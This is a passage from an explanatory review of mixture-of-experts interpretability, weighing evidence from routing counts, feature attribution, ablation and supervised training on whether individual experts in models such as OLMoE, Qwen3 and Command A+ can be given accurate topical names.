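RouterInterp performed best of these methods in every layer of both models. Longer descriptions have an advantage because they can match more passages, but length doesn't fully explain the result. When the language model received whole passages not grouped by feature, and could still list several patterns, its descriptions scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b.

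Even so, a score of 0.49 leaves much of the routing unexplained. In one version of the test, precision was 0.47, so the router had not used the expert in more than half of the passages that the judge accepted. The judge seems reliable, since it agreed with human raters on 86% of 150 sampled examples, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

### Two verdicts on one model

Herbst and colleagues reported F1 scores mostly above 0.8 for their method on OLMoE. When Lasy and colleagues ran the method on the same model, the average F1 score was 0.31, but the two groups tested the labels differently.

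| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What a label has to predict | Where the expert's contribution peaks | Where the router selects the expert |
| Positive test passages | 10, from the expert's top 40 | 15, with at least one token sent to the expert |
| Negative test passages | 10, from other experts' top passages | 85 random ones in which the router never selects the expert |
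| What the judge accepts | A rough fit to the label | A match in context with a specific pattern |
| F1 from accepting everything | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Lasy and colleagues note that these differences make the absolute scores incomparable. They also found that the contribution-based method gave 19% of OLMoE's experts labels so narrow that the labels scored exactly zero.

The rest of this explanation is inference, because neither paper changes one part of the procedure at a time. The proportion of negatives probably explains much of the gap. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of an expert's passages and wrongly accepts 20% of the others. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, precision and recall are both 0.8, and so is F1. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, the judge accepts 12 correct passages and 17 incorrect ones, and F1 falls to 0.55, although the label is just as good.

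The choice of positive passages could explain most of the remaining difference. If routing is even, an OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens. Its top 40 passages contain at most 1,280 of them, or about 0.5%. Herbst and colleagues drew both the passages for writing the label and the positive passages for testing it from those 40. Suppose 2,000 of an expert's 250,000 tokens involve closing LaTeX brackets and get very large outputs, while the rest are a mixture. The top 40 passages could then all be LaTeX, and the label would score perfectly. But positive passages drawn from everything the router sends to the expert would mostly come from the mixture, and the same label would score near zero.

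Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described this hazard in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an early language model. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to share one simple concept, but the top sentences from a different dataset suggested a different one. They recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets. Herbst and colleagues' held-out passages don't provide this check, because they come from the same dataset and the same extreme end of the expert's range.

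The hazard may affect Lasy and colleagues' cluster counts too, since they described each feature from the passages that activated it most. If those descriptions are too specific, related features could seem unrelated, and the experts would appear to have more separate jobs than they do.

The labelers also received different instructions. A model limited to one hypothesis of 12 words or fewer will tend to find one job, while a model shown 45 groups of examples will tend to find several, even though it is instructed to merge similar ones.

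Both verdicts could therefore be true of the same expert. "Closes LaTeX brackets" may describe what an expert does when it contributes most, while a list of unrelated features describes when the router uses it. Any label would be more useful if it came with the share of the expert's total contribution that it covers. In the example above, if the outputs for brackets were ten times as long as the others, the label "the LaTeX expert" would cover only 20,000 of 268,000 units of contribution, or about 7%.

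### Tracing features to experts

*SAE Interprets MoE* approaches the problem from the output side. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of an MoE layer, and asked which experts were responsible for activating each feature. The layer's output $y$ is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, and the autoencoder computes an active feature $m$ by taking the dot product of $y$ with a vector $w_m$ and adding a constant $b_m$. The activation therefore splits exactly into one term per expert:

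$$f_m = w_m \cdot y + b_m = \sum_i g_i\, w_m \cdot E_i(x) + b_m.$$

Suppose three experts' terms are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1, and $b_m$ is −0.1, so the feature's activation is 0.6. The method ignores negative terms, because a feature that an expert strongly suppresses is inactive and so doesn't appear in the data. The first two experts therefore get 62.5% and 37.5% of the credit. The researchers averaged these shares over 1.5 billion tokens and called an expert dominant for a feature if its average share was at least 20%.

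They applied this to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token. In layer 30, the expert with the largest routing weight had 23% of the weight on average, but the expert that contributed most to an active feature supplied 51% of the positive contribution. Of the layer's roughly one million features, 62% had exactly one dominant expert, 23% had two, and about 14% had none.

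GPT-5.5 wrote descriptions for up to 2,000 features that each expert dominated, and then judged whether they fitted a theme:

| Expert | Theme | Share of its features | Share for other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These figures are some of the best evidence that a short name can fit an expert, because they come from thousands of features and include a comparison with other experts. The names are also narrower than "code" or "mathematics", as Herbst and colleagues would expect.

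But the paper reports such shares only for these four experts. Other experts in the layer have two themes. Expert 72 covers algorithms along with exercise and health, expert 111 covers competitive programming in Python and *Star Wars*, and expert 3 covers Christian theology and role-playing games. At least a dozen of the 128 labels combine subjects with no obvious connection, as Lasy and colleagues would expect. The true number of such experts could be higher, because GPT-5.5 wrote each label in at most nine words from a list of common words, and was told to drop minor themes that did not fit.

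The shares also count every feature equally, however rarely it is active. If an expert dominates 900 rare Java features and 100 common features of ordinary prose, 90% of its features are about Java, but it might mostly process prose. The split is also exact only for the part of the layer's output that the autoencoder reproduces, and in layer 30 it failed to reproduce 25% of the variance.

On this evidence, "the Java expert" is a reasonable name for expert 50 if it means that many Java features depend mainly on that expert's output. Concluding that the expert does little else would be risky.

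Grouping the labels makes them less informative. GPT-5.5 sorted the 128 experts into 11 domains, the largest of which were computing (28 experts) and the form of text, such as punctuation and layout (21 experts). Expert 10, whose label concerns the wording of refusals and safety requests, ended up in "Safety and advice" with an expert on recipes. Someone who saw only the group's name could easily misunderstand what its experts do.

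Lasy and colleagues looked for features that cause the router to select an expert, while *SAE Interprets MoE* looked for features that the expert's output activates. Experts may also look more specialized by their outputs than by their inputs because an expert could receive many kinds of tokens and have a large effect on only a few of them. The LaTeX and role-playing experts in OLMoE fit this explanation, since they have low specialization scores for the tokens they receive and much higher ones for the words they promote. The number of experts in a layer could also matter, because Qwen3, with 128, can divide the work more finely than OLMoE, with 64, or gpt-oss-20b, with 32.

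### Specialized neurons in mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues question whether the expert is the right thing to name. They looked for neurons that matter for particular kinds of text, regardless of which expert contains them. They scored each neuron at each token by multiplying its activation, routing weight and output length, then calculated its importance for a set of text as the square root of the sum of its squared scores. They did this for six models on nine sets of text covering general chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each set. The neurons selected using two samples from the same set overlapped by 58–74% on average, depending on the model. The overlap between different sets was 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected for random selections.

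Part of the overlap within a domain could arise just because the same experts are heavily used in both samples. To check, the researchers calculated the overlap expected if the same number of neurons were selected in each expert, but at random. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so the same neurons inside each expert also tend to matter in both samples.

A domain here includes the format of the text as well as its subject. Most subjects had one set of multiple-choice questions and another of free-form text. Averaged over several selection sizes, the neurons selected for a subject's two formats overlapped by only about 35%, while those selected for two samples in the same format overlapped by 61% for free-form text and 67% for multiple choice. Some of the neurons labeled "medical" on the basis of exam questions are therefore probably specific to exam questions rather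 than to medicine.

Neurons selected for exactly one domain are concentrated in a minority of experts. Zhou and colleagues looked for experts that held more of a domain's neurons than expected. These experts made up 13–23% of the total and held 66–83% of the domain's neurons. In the models tested, the router also sent this group more text from that domain than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points. This explains why studies of routing find experts that seem to prefer a topic.

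An expert can be enriched for a domain and still be mostly about other subjects. If medicine accounts for 10% of the single-domain neurons in a layer and 25% of those in one expert, the expert has 2.5 times the expected share, but three-quarters of its single-domain neurons belong to other domains. Calling it "the medical expert" would be wrong for the same reason that "the child expert" was wrong for a group that also contained eight women. A list of the neurons important for medical text would be more accurate, but few people would find it informative.

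Names for experts may also go out of date during training. Routing settles early, but Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons inside experts keep changing. They ranked OLMoE's neurons by importance at the first and last checkpoints of pretraining, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.34. In many of the intervals they examined, neuron rankings shifted noticeably while at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts. An expert labeled at an early checkpoint could therefore still receive much the same tokens later but process them with different neurons.

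## Whether being chosen for a topic shows that an expert is needed for it

A router can select an expert for most legal text even if the model would do just as well on law without it. Routing counts can't rule this out, because they only record what happens when the model runs normally. To find out whether the model needs the expert, a researcher has to remove or change the expert's output and measure how the predictions change. The trigger-and-target test of Herbst and colleagues did not include such an intervention.

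### Usage statistics and the effect of ablation

Engineers often shrink sparse models by pruning (permanently removing) the experts that seem least important. They usually judge importance from statistics collected while the model runs. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested whether four of these statistics predict the effect of ablation: how often the router selects an expert, its average routing weight when selected, the average size of its activations, and how much those activations vary.

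Suppose eight experts process a token. If selection frequency indicates importance, ablating the most frequently selected of the eight should raise the model's loss on the next token more than ablating the least frequently selected. Engmann and colleagues made this comparison at 200 token positions for each statistic and layer. Let $D$ be the increase in loss from ablating the top-ranked expert minus the increase from ablating the bottom-ranked one. The effect size, Cohen's $d$, is the average of $D$ divided by its standard deviation:

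$$d = \frac{\text{mean}(D)}{\text{sd}(D)}.$$

They tested five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), for 60 combinations of statistic and layer. Every effect size ($d$) was smaller than 0.23, and none was reliable after correction for the number of tests. If the differences followed a normal distribution, a $d$ of 0.23 would mean that the top-ranked expert mattered more at 59% of positions, compared with 50% by chance.

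The statistics may still carry a little information. In the full results, 44 of the 60 effects are positive, compared with about half expected by chance, though this is only a rough check because the 60 results are probably not independent. Activation size had a positive effect in 14 of 15 cases, and selection frequency, the statistic closest to routing share, had one in 10 of 15. But the average $d$ for activation size is about 0.06, which is too small to help anyone choose which expert a token needs.

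As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them for the tested token, instead of by an average over many tokens. This produced one signal, in OLMoE's last layer, with $d = 0.231$ and $p = 0.0013$. They take it as evidence that their method can detect an effect of this size.

The signal is doubtful by their own standard, though. They required a second test, which depends less on extreme values, to agree with the first. They dismissed an almost identical effect in the main experiment ($d = 0.222$, for activation variability in Qwen's last layer) because the second test did not agree. For the OLMoE signal, the second test gave $p = 0.019$, which also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01, so the two effects should be treated the same way.

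In Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with larger routing weights tended to change the layer's output more, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74. A high weight is therefore fair evidence of a large contribution to that output. But a large contribution often makes little difference to the model's prediction, so a high weight does not show that the expert is needed.

None of this tests topics directly, because Engmann and colleagues used a general sample of Wikipedia text. How often an expert is used overall might not predict whether the model needs it, even if extra use on legal text predicted that the model needs it for law.

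### Redundancy

To find out why removing an expert with a large contribution matters so little, Engmann and colleagues removed more and more of the eight experts that OLMoE selects for a token, starting with the highest-weighted. They did this in one layer at a time, at 500 token positions. The table gives the average increase in loss, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), for four of the six layers they tested.

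| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

An increase of 0.083 nats in loss multiplies the probability of the correct token by $e^{-0.083} \approx 0.92$. Removing seven of the eight experts therefore lowered that probability by at most 8% on average in the tested layers from 0 to 9. In layer 15, the last one, the average drop was 35%. Most tokens in that layer were hardly affected, with a median increase below 0.02 nats, but for the worst 5% the probability shrank by a factor of 14 or more.

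These results don't mean that OLMoE could run on one expert per layer. All the other layers, and all the other tokens in the damaged layer, were intact, so the model had many ways to make up for the loss. Cutting experts throughout the model is much more harmful. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reports that when this is done to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, its average benchmark score falls from 67.5 with the usual eight experts per token to 66.8 with six, 62.1 with four and 22.7 with two. *EMO* (2026), which proposes a training method that lets small subsets of experts work alone, finds that standard sparse models lose over 10% in performance when they keep a quarter of their experts.

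Redundancy makes it hard to interpret an ablation that has no effect. Suppose experts 3 and 9 both supply the information that a passage is about a lawsuit, and the model needs only one of them. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both ruins the model's answers. A researcher who tested the experts one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters for law. Finding no effect from ablating a single expert is evidence that the model can work without it, but weak evidence that the expert does nothing related to its name.

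In a layer where removing almost any expert does little harm, pruning by selection frequency will seem to work even if the ranking is poor, because pruning at random would work too. Engmann and colleagues think this explains much of the success of existing pruning methods on models like these.

### Six groups of experts in Command A+

One response to redundancy is to ablate a whole group of experts that might have the same function. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, did this with Command A+, Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model. Each layer has 128 routed experts and uses eight per token, plus one shared expert. They recorded routing on known kinds of text and formed six groups of 16 experts, each containing the experts the router most favored for one kind: Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code or general reasoning. They fixed the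 groups and the hypothesis for each before ablating anything, so they could not adjust a name to fit the results.

To ablate a group of experts, they prevented the router from selecting it and let the next-best experts take its place, whereas Engmann and colleagues had left the removed experts' places unfilled. A group therefore counts as needed here only if the substitutes can't do what it does.

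A group had to pass two tests to count as a module:

- Ablating it must raise the loss on its own kind of text by more than ablating 16 random experts does. The bar was the average effect of about ten random groups plus two standard deviations.
- The worst side effect on another kind of text must be at most one third of the intended effect.

| Group | Increase in loss on its own text | Bar set by random groups | Worst side effect | One third of the intended effect |
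|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | 0.12 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.16 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | – |

The Arabic group passes comfortably, with a side effect of 0.43 against a limit of 0.60. Ablating it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49, a factor of six. The Spanish group passes by 0.002 nats, and its side effect and limit both round to 0.43. The code group fails by 0.009 nats, because its side effect on mathematics is 0.17 and its limit, a third of 0.49, is about 0.16. The mathematics group passes, so on these figures three of the six groups are modules.

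Salomone and colleagues also applied a stricter version of the rule that allows for sampling error. It uses the low end of the confidence interval for the intended effect and the high end for the side effect. Spanish fails because the low end for its intended effect is 1.23, and a third of that, 0.41, is already less than the estimated side effect. Mathematics also fails. Arabic, with a low end of 1.73 and therefore a limit of 0.58, is the only group that still passes.

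#### How the verdict changes with the measurement

The Spanish group was selective on FLoRes-200, a set of translated passages, but not clearly so on Wikipedia articles, where the side effect on Arabic appeared. Both tests used the same model, so a researcher who tested only on the translated passages would have reported a Spanish module.

For mathematics, the result depends on whether the model is scored on likelihood or accuracy. The table reports likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to a correct solution written by someone else. By that measure, ablating the mathematics group did little harm to general reasoning. When the model had to solve problems itself, its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 on general questions, so the unintended drop was more than two thirds the size of the intended one. Salomone and colleagues suggest that mathematics and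 general reasoning share a reasoning process that the model uses only when it has to work out an answer.

The results for the code group were the reverse. Ablating it did not change accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but raised the loss on the text of those problems by 1.29 nats and on mathematics text by 0.62 nats. The group clearly helps the model process code, but it is uncertain whether the model needs it to write working programs.

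The accuracy results are imprecise because the tests were small. The general test had 80 questions, the programming test 60 and the mathematics test only 25, so the 16-point fall in mathematics amounts to four questions. Salomone and colleagues ran each test only once. They did check that compressing the model's weights to 4 bits had not caused the result. In the uncompressed model, the Arabic group had an effect of 1.81 nats and was again the only group to pass the stricter rule. Spanish missed even the original rule by 0.015.

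#### How far the Arabic result goes

The surviving name, Arabic, is for a language, not a subject or a skill. Salomone and colleagues point out that a router can easily separate Arabic because it has its own script and vocabulary, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese has them too and its group failed clearly. For side effects, the table compares languages only with other languages and skills only with other skills, so the result shows that the Arabic group is selective among languages but not what removing it does to mathematics or code.

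The rule may also be too strict for the other groups, since it doesn't account for the harm that removing any 16 experts would cause. Ablating the Spanish group raised Arabic loss by 0.43, which is below the bar of 0.64 for Arabic and so within the normal range for random groups. The increase may be ordinary damage and not a sign that Spanish and Arabic share experts, although the two groups do have two experts in common. A fairer rule would count only the part of each side effect that exceeds the random-expert baseline for that kind of text.

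The way the groups seem to have been formed is also a problem. The description implies that each group is a set of 16 expert numbers, which the researchers masked in every layer. But an expert's number means nothing outside its layer. A number could be in the code group because the experts with that number handle code in a few layers, and masking it everywhere would also remove unrelated experts from the other layers. This would cause side effects even if the individual code experts were selective.

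As a positive control, Salomone and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier work had found separate experts for languages and for tasks, and they recovered that division. But the comparison they report is between sets of experts that the router favors, so it shows that their routing analysis can find separate groups, not that their ablation test would detect a selective group.

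The study gives good evidence that routing preferences often fail to identify selective groups, and weaker evidence about how many selective experts Command A+ has. It covers one main model and did not test any group for safety-related behavior. It also shows that being widely used is different from being needed. Masking as many as 32 of the experts most shared across all kinds of text lowered accuracy on general questions by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse.

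### Evidence that single experts matter

Some experiments have found that blocking a single expert has a clear effect. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes a small model that places tokens and experts in a shared space and sends each token to the experts nearest in direction. The researchers labeled experts by the words that their outputs promote, then blocked them one at a time. Blocking an expert labeled "temporal" lowered the probability of time words by 33.7% on relevant prompts, and blocking one labeled "geographic" lowered the probability of place names by 23.2%. Blocking random experts had no effect. Blocking up to 99 of the temporal expert's neighbors along with it did not increase the effect, so the neighbors were not acting as backups.

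The random baseline is too easy to beat. The model selects four of 1,024 experts at a time, so a randomly chosen expert is very unlikely to be active, and blocking an inactive expert changes nothing. A better comparison would block another expert that the router had selected for the same prompt. Blocking the experts labeled for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect for the same reason, since the router rarely selected them for the test prompts.

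In a more convincing test, replacing the geographic expert's output vector lowered the probability of place names by 45.8% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts.

But these experts are much simpler than those in most sparse models. Each computes a single number from the hidden state and uses it to scale one fixed output vector, so it is equivalent to one of the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert. The model has about 80 million parameters, and inspection suggested that only about 15% of its experts had one clear meaning. The results support naming some neurons, but how far they apply to larger experts is uncertain.

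#### Tracing a fact to an expert

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied full-sized experts using restoration, which is roughly the opposite of ablation. They damaged the model's input and tested which components could repair the prediction:

- They gave the model a prompt such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how strongly it preferred the right answer, Virginia, to a wrong one, Milan.
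- They added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which weakened the preference.
- They took one component's output from the undamaged run, put it into the damaged run at the last token, and measured how much of the preference returned.

A layer and an expert were chosen using 128 facts, and the choice was then tested on 128 others. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, restoring the whole expert output of layer 44 raised the preference for one answer over the other (the difference between their scores before the softmax) by 0.90 on average. Restoring only expert 69 in that layer raised it by 0.46, about half as much.

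The controls are better than in most studies of this kind. Lu and colleagues compared expert 69 with other experts the router had selected for the same prompt, and expert 69 exceeded their average by 0.44. The advantage shrank but remained after they scaled the restored vectors to equal length. When they restored the expert's output from a different fact, the preference did not recover at all, so the output carried information about the particular fact.

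The router selected this expert for 116 of the 128 test prompts, compared with about 8 if routing were even, but the expert's effect varied greatly by type of fact. Restoring it raised the preference by 1.24 for administrative regions and 1.07 for countries, but by only 0.02 for genres and 0.04 for the position that an athlete plays. "An expert that helps to complete statements about places" would fit these figures better than "the fact expert", although each figure rests on only six or seven prompts. Lu and colleagues tested the expert only on facts.

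Restoration also shows only that the expert's output can help repair a damaged prediction, not that the model needs the expert in normal use. If someone removed expert 69 from an undamaged run, other experts might supply enough of the same information. The repair was also incomplete, since the right answer never became the model's top prediction.

In Mixtral, the same method did not single out an expert. The expert chosen using the first set of facts helped less than the other expert selected with it. However, restoring both selected experts worked better than restoring random pairs, by 0.30 on average. The fact depended on the two experts together, so naming either one alone would have been misleading.

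#### Promoting an expert and removing it

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, compared the effects of making a model use certain experts more with the effects of removing one. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found the expert that the router most often ranked first for Chinese religious words. They then raised those experts' router scores in 16 middle layers while the model read neutral English prompts. This made English religious words seven times as likely as raising the scores of random experts did. Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the model was not simply repeating the words used to find the experts.

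The religious words were still rare, with a total probability of about 0.8%, and the model's text hardly changed. Promoting the experts named for some other topics gave worse results. For nature, it made words about nature less likely and religious words more likely.

When Athmaram and colleagues removed one of these experts from a prompt where the router had selected it, they found no reliable effect. For religion, the probability of relevant words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than after removing a comparable expert, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04. They consider the result inconclusive because other experts may have compensated. The religion experts can push the model toward religious words, but this result doesn't show that the model needs any one of them.

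### Needed, but for what?

Some ablations do have large effects. Zhou and colleagues removed the 10% of neurons that mattered most for code, regardless of where they were in the layer. In all six models, scores on two programming benchmarks fell to 0.4% or less. Removing the neurons for mathematics had a similar effect on mathematics problems. Removing 10% of neurons at random never lowered the score on any task by more than 16 percentage points.

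This shows that those neurons are necessary for the models to write code, but not that they are used only for code. The researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks from the matching domain, so a score of zero could mean that the model could no longer write Python or that it could no longer write coherent text of any kind. The selected neurons also belong to many experts, so the result doesn't justify naming any one of them for code.

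An increase in score can mislead too. In Qwen1.5-MoE, removing the neurons for medical multiple-choice questions raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical test, from 14.6% to 46.4%, but the model's medical knowledge had probably not improved. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, while the damaged one mostly answered "yes" or "no", which are correct more often.

In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found whole experts that a model needs to perform well. Removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its average score on nine benchmarks from 70.2 to 55.0, while removing random experts had no measurable effect. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten experts lowered the average on five difficult reasoning tests from 75.6 to 1.8.

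These experts do not specialize in a topic. They produce a few enormous values in the hidden states. Later layers use these values to create "attention sinks", tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever the text is about. Su and colleagues identified the same experts using general web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code.

A researcher who chose tests carelessly could still give the three Qwen3 experts a topical name. Removing them lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, by 47 percentage points, and the score on an easy science test by only 3. With just those two tests, the side effect would have been far below one third of the intended effect, and the name "the mathematics experts" would have passed. Adding MMLU would have exposed the mistake, because the loss there was 22 points, nearly half the loss on GSM8K.

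The problem is older than language models. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated computer chip whose workings engineers already understood. They disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, would still start. All three games still started in 1,565 cases, and all three failed in 1,560. In the remaining 385 cases, one or two games failed, and some of these transistors were necessary for only a single game.

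A transistor can be necessary for only one of the three games tested without being specialized for that game. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, by the usual logic of ablation, that a transistor only Donkey Kong depends on is a Donkey Kong transistor. Each transistor is part of some simple operation, such as adding two numbers. Donkey Kong happens to depend on that operation in a way that the other two games don't, and a fourth game might depend on it as well.

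The comparison is limited because a chip has far less redundancy than a language model and no training process that could make its parts specialize in games. But the reasoning about names still applies. Suppose ablating an expert ruins a model's performance on contracts and leaves code, arithmetic and fiction intact. The expert might specialize in law, or it might track cross-references between numbered clauses, which only the contracts contained. To distinguish these, a researcher would have to test the ablated model on a legal argument written as ordinary prose and on a safety manual full of numbered cross-references.

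## Whether training can make an expert match the name it is given

Designers who name an expert before training can train it to fit the name, which an analyst who names it afterward can't do. They can choose the data it learns from, label the tokens it should process, or penalize it for behaving unlike its role. None of these methods sets the expert's function directly, so an expert trained on legal text and named "the law expert" might still do a different job.

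### Two earlier attempts

Neural module networks, an approach from the 2010s, answer a question by running a series of small networks, each named for a step. If the question is whether all the dogs in a picture are black, a "find" module should locate the dogs and a "filter" module should keep the black ones. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) compared the modules' outputs with the steps in their names and found that the two often differed. If training rewards only the right final answer, "find" can pass on any signal that helps the later modules. When the researchers also trained the modules on correct intermediate outputs and changed some of their designs, the outputs matched the names much more closely, with little loss of accuracy.

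Concept bottleneck models apply this kind of supervision to every named unit. They predict a list of concepts chosen by a person and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that the units carried information beyond their concepts, a problem called leakage. For example, a unit for "yellow wings" might output 0.91 for most canaries and 0.97 for most goldfinches. Both outputs correctly indicate yellow wings, but the rest of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. A test of whether the unit detects yellow wings would not reveal this leakage.

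### Four experts modeled on the brain

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (MiCRo) uses similar supervision for whole experts. AlKhamissi and colleagues copied each layer of a small pretrained model four times and named the copies Language, Logic, Social and World. Each copy has its own attention step and feed-forward network, whereas experts in most sparse models share one attention step. Each token goes to only one copy per layer.

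The experts are named after brain networks, but they learned their roles from 3,055 worked examples drawn from 19 existing datasets. Some already included step-by-step solutions, and OpenAI's o1 wrote solutions for the rest. GPT-4o then assigned each sentence of each solution to one of the four experts, and each token got the label of its sentence.

| Expert | Brain network | Source of the examples |
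|---|---|---|
| Language | Language network | No set of its own |
| Logic | Multiple demand network, active in difficult tasks | Mathematics, logic and physics problems |
| Social | Theory of mind network, active in reasoning about mental states | Irony, humor, emotions and false beliefs |
| World | Default mode network, active in rest, memory and self-reflection | Biology, chemistry, everyday physics and invented worlds |

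Training has three stages:

- The researchers train only the experts, and send each token to the expert that GPT-4o chose for it.
- They freeze the experts and train the routers on the same examples. The routers no longer see GPT-4o's labels, and learn which experts to use by trying to predict the next token.
- They train the whole model on 939,000 general examples with no expert labels.

In the version built on Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the experts kept their division of labor through the last stage of training. That stage could easily have erased it, because the labeled examples are only about 0.3% as numerous as those in the last stage. The routing stayed nearly the same throughout, consistent with the finding that routing in other models settles early.

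The names don't fit the data equally well. "Logic" describes its examples fairly well, apart from those about physics. "World" covers chemistry questions and stories about invented places, which have little to do with the resting brain activity the name is based on. Physics examples are split between Logic and World. AlKhamissi and colleagues note recent evidence that people use a separate brain network to reason about physical events, and suggest adding a module for it.

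#### Which experts the router uses

To test the routing, AlKhamissi and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 questions and answers for each domain. The router sent most social questions to the Social expert and most arithmetic to the Logic expert. In the early layers it favored the Language expert whatever the question was about, although the training did not require this.

These questions are not an independent test of the names, because GPT-5 worked from the same descriptions of the four brain networks that GPT-4o had used to label the training sentences. If the descriptions distinguished Social from World incorrectly, both the training and the test would contain the same mistake.

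A better check used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated for other purposes. The probability of routing to the Social expert correlated at 0.7 with ratings of how much a sentence concerned mental states, so the ratings account for about half of the variation ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). Routing to the World expert rose with ratings for physical objects and places. Routing to the Language expert rose somewhat with ratings for grammar and plausibility, mainly in the early layers. None of the ratings were relevant to the Logic expert.

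This is good evidence that the router responds to something people would recognize as social content. But the test does not separate topic from vocabulary, so the router may be responding to words such as "thinks" and "angry".

#### What happens when an expert is missing

Ablating the Logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems in GSM8K and MATH, while ablating the Social expert slightly improved it. Ablating the Language expert hurt performance on nearly every task. AlKhamissi and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in a bar chart. On MMLU and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert and others on several.

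The result for Logic supports its name better than routing counts could, because it shows that the model relies on that expert for mathematics and not on the Social expert. The result for Language is consistent with a module that does basic processing for all the others, which would make it necessary but not selective.

The Social expert's name has much less support, because none of the four benchmarks mainly tests social reasoning. An expert can be useless for arithmetic without being needed for understanding people. The more direct evidence comes from sample answers, which were coherent but lacked empathy when the researchers removed the Social expert. Removing an expert that only supplied sympathetic phrases, without keeping track of what anyone believes, could have the same effect. Testing the model on questions about false beliefs with the Social expert removed would help distinguish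 these possibilities.

#### The cost of specialization

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared MiCRo with two models trained on the same data. One had the same four-way architecture but no assigned roles, and the other was an ordinary dense model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Version | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | Dense | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
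| | Four experts, no roles | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| | MiCRo | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion | Dense | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| | Four experts, no roles | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| | MiCRo | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

MiCRo scored higher than the model without roles in seven of the eight comparisons, although some differences are tiny. It scored lower than the dense model in seven of eight. Most of these gaps are small, but the 3.2-point gap on MMLU for the larger model is several times the standard error. According to the paper's abstract, MiCRo "outperforms or matches comparable baselines", which is true for the model without roles but overstates its results against the dense model.

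The paper also reports higher scores for MiCRo with an expert removed. On MMLU and BBH, the score for each group of questions is the best one obtained by removing one expert or none. Choosing the best option after seeing the scores tends to raise the result even if the experts are interchangeable, so these gains are weak evidence that the experts match their names.

The comparison with the model without roles also does not show that the names themselves helped, because that model lacked both the labels and the staged training. Training a third model in the same stages, but with GPT-4o's labels shuffled among the sentences, would show whether a meaningful division does better than an arbitrary one.

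#### When the same training fails

The method worked less well with shared attention, the standard design. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model specialized as intended, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model did not. Two smaller SmolLM2 models specialized partially and often used the Language expert regardless of the subject.

This matters because most large sparse models use the standard design. All of these models received the same names and labeled examples, and someone who knew only how they were trained could not have said which ones matched the names. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not tested either design on a base model larger than 3 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

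### Tests borrowed from neuroscience

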